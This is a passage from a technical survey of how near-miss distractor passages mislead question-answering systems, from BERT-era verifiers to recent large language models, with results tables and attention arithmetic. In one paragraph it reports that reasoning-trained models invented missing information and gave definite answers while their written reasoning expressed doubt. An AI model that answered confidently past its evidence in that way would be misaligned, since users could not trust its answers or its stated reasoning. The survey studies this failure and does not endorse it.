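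In one SQuAD 2.0 example, the question is "What naval base fell to the Normans?" and the candidate answer is Dyrrachium. Together they form the statement "The naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans." The entailment model rejects the answer because the passage says that this base "fell again to Byzantine hands", which matches the statement's verb and base but not its conqueror.

The check tests whether the sentence supports the answer, so a true answer can fail it. Ted Danson does play the bad guy in *The Good Place*, but the model rejected that answer because the sentence says only that he plays a character who introduces the heroine to a kind of heaven.

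An entailment model trained only on MNLI's general sentence pairs rejected 78.5% of the candidates for SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. It accepted 82.5% of the right answers to answerable ones. On an even mixture of such cases, about 21% of the answers it accepted would be wrong:

21.5 / (21.5 + 82.5) ≈ 0.21

That is a strong result for a model that hadn't trained on SQuAD 2.0. But across five datasets, models trained only on entailment data were poor verifiers by themselves. Chen and colleagues got better results by also training on statements made from question answering data and combining the verifier's probability with the original model's. When the system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, this approach raised F1 from 81.6 to 87.1.

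They then examined 100 of this verifier's errors on SQuAD 2.0. The entailment model caused 68 of them, and the two rewriting steps caused 9. In 69 of the 100 errors, the verifier rejected a correct answer, a common risk of requiring explicit support.

The verifier could also miss a reversed role. In an example from another dataset, the question asks for the brother of Daryl, a character in *The Walking Dead*. The candidate answer is "Daryl", and the sentence says that Merle Dixon has a younger brother, Daryl. The verifier accepted the answer even though it names the person the question is about.

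### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests suggest that a verifier needs to be trained on near misses. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) studies models that label a claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. When the "not enough information" training examples contained only placeholder text instead of evidence, the language model DeBERTa learned to recognize them perfectly. But its F1 for that label was zero on related passages that didn't settle the claim, because it had learned to detect missing text rather than missing support. RoBERTa and SciBERT failed in the same way.

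Some mismatches are subtler than a changed name. *StepGap* (2026) combines an entailment model with a large language model to check each step of a longer answer. In 6 of the 13 faulty steps the system missed, the evidence was less specific than the question required, such as only a year when the question asked for a birth date.

*SIN-Bench* (2026) tested large models on evidence from scientific papers. In its hardest cases, the answer was right but the evidence was ambiguous or insufficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 41.7% of these cases correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 25.0% and GPT-5 20.8%. The scores were much higher when the evidence was clearly irrelevant. These models date from 2025, and some of the hardest cases may be open to dispute.

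*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that a small model trained specifically to check facts did much worse than larger models when the check required combining several facts. This weakness limits the practical advantage of a small verifier, which is that it takes less compute to run on every answer.

A verifier's decisions also depend on what it compares the answer with. Sekharan and colleagues looked at answers from Claude Opus 4.6 that didn't exactly match the reference answers to answerable questions. Their verifier, gpt-6-luna, accepted 95.3% of them when given the passage and question, but only 35.5% when judging whether they meant the same as a reference. The passage can support an answer that includes more or less detail than the reference. Neither figure measures how often the verifier would accept a near miss.

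### Near misses within reach of each method

| Method | Near misses it targets | Outside knowledge | Can it abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rules | None directly, since they only align related words | ConceptNet | Not in the SQuAD 1.1 tests |
| Consistency loss | Antonyms and "not" in questions with two candidates | A list of antonyms and rules for reversing questions | No |
| Context-constraint loss | None specifically | None beyond BERT's own vectors | No |
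| Answer verifier | Any mismatch it has learned to recognize | Unanswerable questions or labeled sentence pairs | Yes |

Verifiers cover the widest range because they learn to assess the whole sentence. This means they can take into account a changed verb or an added condition, which the attention and consistency rules don't test. But verifiers are learned models too, so they can have the same weaknesses as the reader they check.

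If a verifier rejects "Jeff Dean" in the Super Bowl example, the system abstains. To recover "John Elway", the verifier would also have to check the reader's other candidates. With ten candidates, as in reranking by names, it would run up to ten checks per question.

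## Near-miss passages given to large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time instead of selecting a span. It can reword the passage, combine facts from several sentences, or answer from memory without using the passage. Its input also tends to be longer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages that look relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The near miss is then often a whole passage, which may be on the right topic but lack the answer, or may give a wrong one.

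Instead of near-miss passages, many studies of distraction use irrelevant text, such as a sentence about computers before a question about Germany. Irrelevant text contains no competing answer, so a model that becomes less accurate when given it won't necessarily choose near-miss answers.

### Answers from memory

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured how much memory contributes to a model's answers, using small language models called nanochat, whose training text is public. For 70.9% of SQuAD's development questions, they found a document in that text that answered the question. On these questions, a nanochat model with 2.2 billion parameters was right 16.7% of the time without a passage and 72.1% of the time with the SQuAD passage.

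The models did better on questions whose answers were in their training text, even when the passage they were given contained the answer. Gu and colleagues conclude that memory and the passage complement each other, though questions about widely documented facts may also be easier to answer from a passage.

Distractor tests are harder to interpret when a model may have learned the answers in training. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, a common source of training text. A model that answers "John Elway" despite the added sentence about Jeff Dean may have distinguished the event in that sentence from the one in the question, or it may have learned in training who played in Super Bowl XXXIII. Passages about invented people and events would separate the two explanations.

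### SQuAD tests of recent models

There appears to be no published AddSent test of a large language model from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 AddSent scores from Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh are for much smaller ELECTRA models.

Sekharan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SQuAD 2.0. When the models answered questions labeled unanswerable, a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well the passage supported it, and accepted most of them. Only 20 of Claude's 426 answers and 12 of Gemini's 564 scored below 0.2, which is 0.4% and 0.2% of the unanswerable questions. Each model declined only about 3% of the answerable questions, so these low rates weren't the result of abstaining too readily.

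If the judge is right, these models rarely give a clearly unsupported answer on SQuAD 2.0. The test conditions may have helped, since a program had optimized the prompt and the required output format included an explicit way to abstain.

Older models did worse on a broader test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covered 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning correctly abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. But many of the datasets contain questions that no passage could settle, such as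 matters of opinion, so these averages are weak evidence about near misses in particular.

### Random and hard distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared irrelevant text with text written to resemble the question. They gave models each question in a clean version, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, or with a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. Three of their eleven datasets test question answering with retrieved passages. The average scores on those three were:

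| Model | Clean | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64.8 | 58.1 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.4 |

Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 34 points, compared with 2 for a random document. The size of the drop varied by dataset. With hard negatives, the model's score fell from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA and from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that did worse with random documents than with hard negatives.

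The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from the smallest DeepSeek model and is a drop in the harmonic mean of its scores on all eleven datasets, which a single very low score can pull down. With hard negatives, this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. If that score had stayed at 10.2, the overall drop would have been about 43%.

The hard negatives were also filtered differently from AddSent's distractors. Lee and colleagues removed any that helped a model solve the problem, whereas for AddSent, people removed sentences that conflicted with the right answer.

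They then sorted distractors into five groups by how similar they were to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that the models spent the extra steps considering text that looked relevant. This fits the word-matching explanation of AddSent's success. However, the similarity score covers a whole text, so it can't show whether the models overlooked a changed name, date or verb.

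### Prompts and training

Lee and colleagues also tried several remedies. They tested a prompt designed to help models find evidence in long inputs. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, using questions with and without distractors. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. One version rewarded only correct final answers. The other also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked section of its reasoning. A judge model compared that section with the true source.

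The average scores on the three question answering datasets with hard negatives were:

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Rewarding the source as well as the answer gave the best averages over all eleven datasets. On question answering alone, the advantage was small, and the DeepSeek model did better when training rewarded only the answer. Even then, it recovered less than half of what it had lost from its clean score of 56.3.

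The failure of fine-tuning is surprising, because training on distractors raised BERT's scores far more than any other remedy. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. Some of BERT's apparent advantage may also come from a closer match between training and test. The BERT studies used the same kind of question for both, often with distractors generated by the same rules, whereas the fine-tuning set here drew its questions from different sources than the benchmark.

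### How accuracy falls as hard passages accumulate

A retrieval system can return many distracting passages at once. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the share of hard passages while keeping the input's length fixed. Each input had one passage with the answer, mixed with hard passages and easy filler that repeated sentences such as "The grass is green."

A keyword search of Wikipedia supplied the hard passages, and GPT-4o mini removed any that contained the answer. They are on topic, but nobody edited them to contradict or imitate the true answer sentence. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was:

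| Share of distractors that are hard | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% |

Llama lost 14.5 points as the share of hard passages rose from 0% to 10%, and another 10.5 as it rose to 100%, so the first tenth caused 58% of the loss. Each score covers 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared on most datasets and at most input lengths.

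An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 passages of 100 to 150 tokens each, so the "first drop" of 10% is roughly 100 hard passages. Many retrieval systems supply far fewer passages, so the study's shortest inputs, at 4,000 tokens or about 30 passages, are a better guide for them. At that length, replacing all the filler with hard passages lowered Llama's accuracy from 89.0% to 82.5% and Qwen3-Next's from 93.0% to 88.0%.

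### Competition for attention

Gao and colleagues attribute the steep start to how attention is computed. These models contain many attention heads. Each head scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and passes on a weighted mix of the tokens' information.

Suppose a head gives the right passage a score of 9, each hard distractor 8 and each easy one 1. With N distractors, of which a share p are hard, the right passage receives

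attention = 1 / (1 + N[(1 − p)e^(−8) + p e^(−1)])

The exponents are the gaps between the right passage's score and those of the easy and hard distractors. With 100 distractors, the result is:

| Hard distractors | Attention on the right passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% |
| 1 | 71.4% |
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 20 | 11.9% |
| 100 | 2.6% |

The first few hard distractors take most of the attention because they compete mainly with the right passage. Each later one takes less from the right passage because it also competes with the earlier hard distractors.

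To test the assumption about scores, Gao and colleagues measured the scores in the Llama 3.1 8B attention heads that retrieve information from the input. The right passage scored 7 to 10 above the easy filler but only 2 to 3 above the hard passages. On average, a hard token therefore received about 340 times as much attention as an easy one. When 10% of the distractors are hard, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

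These measurements support the explanation but don't prove that lost attention causes the wrong answers. Sharpening the softmax, which should direct more attention to the right passage, made Llama less accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change disrupted a model trained with the normal setting.

By the same arithmetic, a filter has to catch nearly every hard passage. One experiment started with 80% hard passages and removed only those, while another started with 20% hard passages and removed only random ones. As the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about equally in both, so that gain came from shortening the input. Removing hard passages gave a clear extra benefit only in the final step, when their share fell from 44% to 3%.

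### Irrelevant text and attention heads

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied why irrelevant text lowers the score of the right answer even though it suggests no alternative. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Placing different sentences before it changed the score of "Berlin", before softmax, as follows:

| Added sentence | Type | Change in the score |
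|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Gives the answer | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Related | +1.8 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Contradicts the answer | −2.6 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Irrelevant | −2.3 |

The sentence about France is the closest to an AddSent distractor, because it changes the country and names a different city. It raised the score of "Berlin", perhaps by showing the model what kind of answer to give. It may have raised the score of "Paris" even more, so we can't tell from the increase for "Berlin" alone which city the model would name.

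For irrelevant text, Kukreja and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended to the added sentence while contributing less to the right answer. They call these intrusion heads. The heads passed on information about computers, but this barely lowered the score of "Berlin" directly. Most of the drop in its score occurred because the heads passed on less useful information from the question.

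This suggested, as a remedy, stopping these heads from attending to the added text when the model predicts the next token. Each head's attention must still sum to 1, so the rest of the input gets a larger share. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the added text, blocking that text multiplies the other shares by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

In four models with about 7 billion parameters, blocking about ten attention heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four tasks. Two tasks were arithmetic word problems. The other two were question answering with the supporting passages kept in the input, where blocking recovered 48.5% of the lost accuracy on HotpotQA and 63.3% on PubMedQA. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 30.5% on average, because the larger set included heads that also attend to useful passages.

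The method probably protects less against near misses. It stops the chosen heads from attending to any of the added text, relevant or not. The heads that retrieve answers from useful passages are mostly different, and they can still attend to a sentence about the Champ Bowl.

### Filtering passages before answering

In *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026), a separate small classifier, the "sieve", reads the question with five retrieved passages and estimates the chance that they include a distractor. If the chance is at least 50%, the system abstains. Otherwise the passages go to the "sage", a version of Llama 3 8B trained to answer or to report that the evidence is missing. The language model is about 54 times the size of the classifier, so abstaining at the first stage saves computation.

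Their distractors resemble the near misses in extractive question answering more closely than those of the other studies. They also measured how each kind affects an ordinary language model, by changing one of the passages for 327 Natural Questions items:

| Changed passage | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world. | 32.4% |
| Conflicting | Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world. | 24.5% |
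| Adversarial | A similar statement about a different subject | 30.0% |
| Negated | The Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world. | 54.7% |

The adversarial type is the most like AddSent, since it changes the subject and doesn't contradict the true statement. It lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points here, but by 10.5 points on a small set of 57 medical questions. The negated passages raised accuracy by 22 points. They repeat the right answer while denying it, and the model apparently responded more to the repeated name than to the negation. Won and colleagues attribute this to word overlap and memory.

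The full system was 79.6% accurate on 226 Natural Questions items, compared with 10.2% for an ordinary language model. Most of that gap comes from the scoring. If the passages include a distractor, only abstaining counts as correct, so even a right answer is marked wrong. Only 51 of the 226 items call for an answer, so a model that always answers can't score above 22.6%, while a program that always abstains would score 77.4%. On the medical dataset MedQA, always abstaining would score 76.4%, which is higher than the system's 68.2%.

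On MedQA, the system gave 46 right answers and 140 incorrect ones, while DTA-chatQA, a language model trained to abstain, gave 54 right and 319 incorrect. The system therefore gave 8 fewer right answers and 179 fewer incorrect ones, a much better ratio than that of the exact-name constraint on BERT, which lost about one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. But about three-quarters of the MedQA items called for abstention, and some of the 319 answers counted as incorrect may have been right despite a distractor.

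The classifier may also have learned to recognize generated text, since a language model wrote the distracting passages and the ordinary ones came from a search. After training on astronomy questions, the classifier caught every negated and adversarial item in the medical test. Won and colleagues take this as evidence that it detects inconsistency in any field, but a classifier that recognized generated text would do equally well. Adding generated passages that support the right answer would distinguish the two explanations.

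### Comparison with constraints on a span

Zhou and colleagues' constraints score the sentence behind each candidate answer, so they can lower one candidate and raise another. The filter makes one decision for all five passages, so when it abstains, it discards the passage with the right answer along with the misleading one.

Won and colleagues partly solve this with a second step. They remove each passage in turn, run the classifier again, and send the cleaned set to the language model. On 113 items that the classifier had flagged, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. But removing one passage at a time can't clean a set that contains two misleading passages, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that leaving even a few hard passages in a long input can cause much of the loss in accuracy.

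The constraints also show which pair of names or words caused a rejection. The classifier needs no word lists or grammatical analysis, so it avoids the extraction errors made by Zhou and colleagues' program, but it doesn't identify the mismatch. If two sources really disagree, the user may need to know what they disagree about.

### Checking what the model wrote

A program can also check the answer after the model has written it. A generated answer often states a complete claim, such as "John Elway was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII", which the program can compare directly with the source. Entailment verifiers for extracted spans first have to turn the question and span into such a claim.

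Conformal factuality filtering scores each claim in a response and deletes those below a threshold, which researchers set using labeled examples. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests this filtering with added distractor claims, using a threshold set on data without distractors. With three small models, including Qwen3-4B, factuality fell sharply as the proportion of distractors rose from zero to one half.

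An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If 10 of 100 claims are false, it keeps 81 true claims and 1 false one, so 98.8% of the remaining claims are true. If 50 are false, it keeps 45 true claims and 5 false ones, and the true share drops to 90%. Distractors that resemble true claims would pass the filter more often, lowering that share further.

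A single score for the whole claim doesn't show whether the name, the date or the verb is wrong. Zhou and colleagues' comparisons could show which one is. Some of them would be easier to make with a written claim such as "Ann hired Ben" than with the extracted span "Ben", because the claim shows who did the hiring.

### The extractive diagnosis in large models

The finding from extractive question answering that carries over best to large language models is that text resembling the question usually does more harm than unrelated text. Negation also has a similar effect on both kinds of model. The language model in Won and colleagues' test did better when a passage denied the right answer, and RoBERTa often gave the same answer to a question and its negation.

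Large language models may pick near-miss answers for different reasons than BERT did. BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 had learned that every passage contains an answer, but large language models learn from many kinds of text and can respond that an answer is missing. These studies also don't test whether similar internal vectors for words such as "America" and "Canada" still cause errors.

These studies also leave open whether models notice when a passage has the right names but the wrong predicate. Won and colleagues negate predicates, but they don't separately test replacing a verb, such as "discovered" with "studied". A direct test would use invented facts, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and would change only the name, the date or the verb in each distractor. It would also count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because otherwise a model that abstains whenever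 two passages look alike would seem to have solved the problem.
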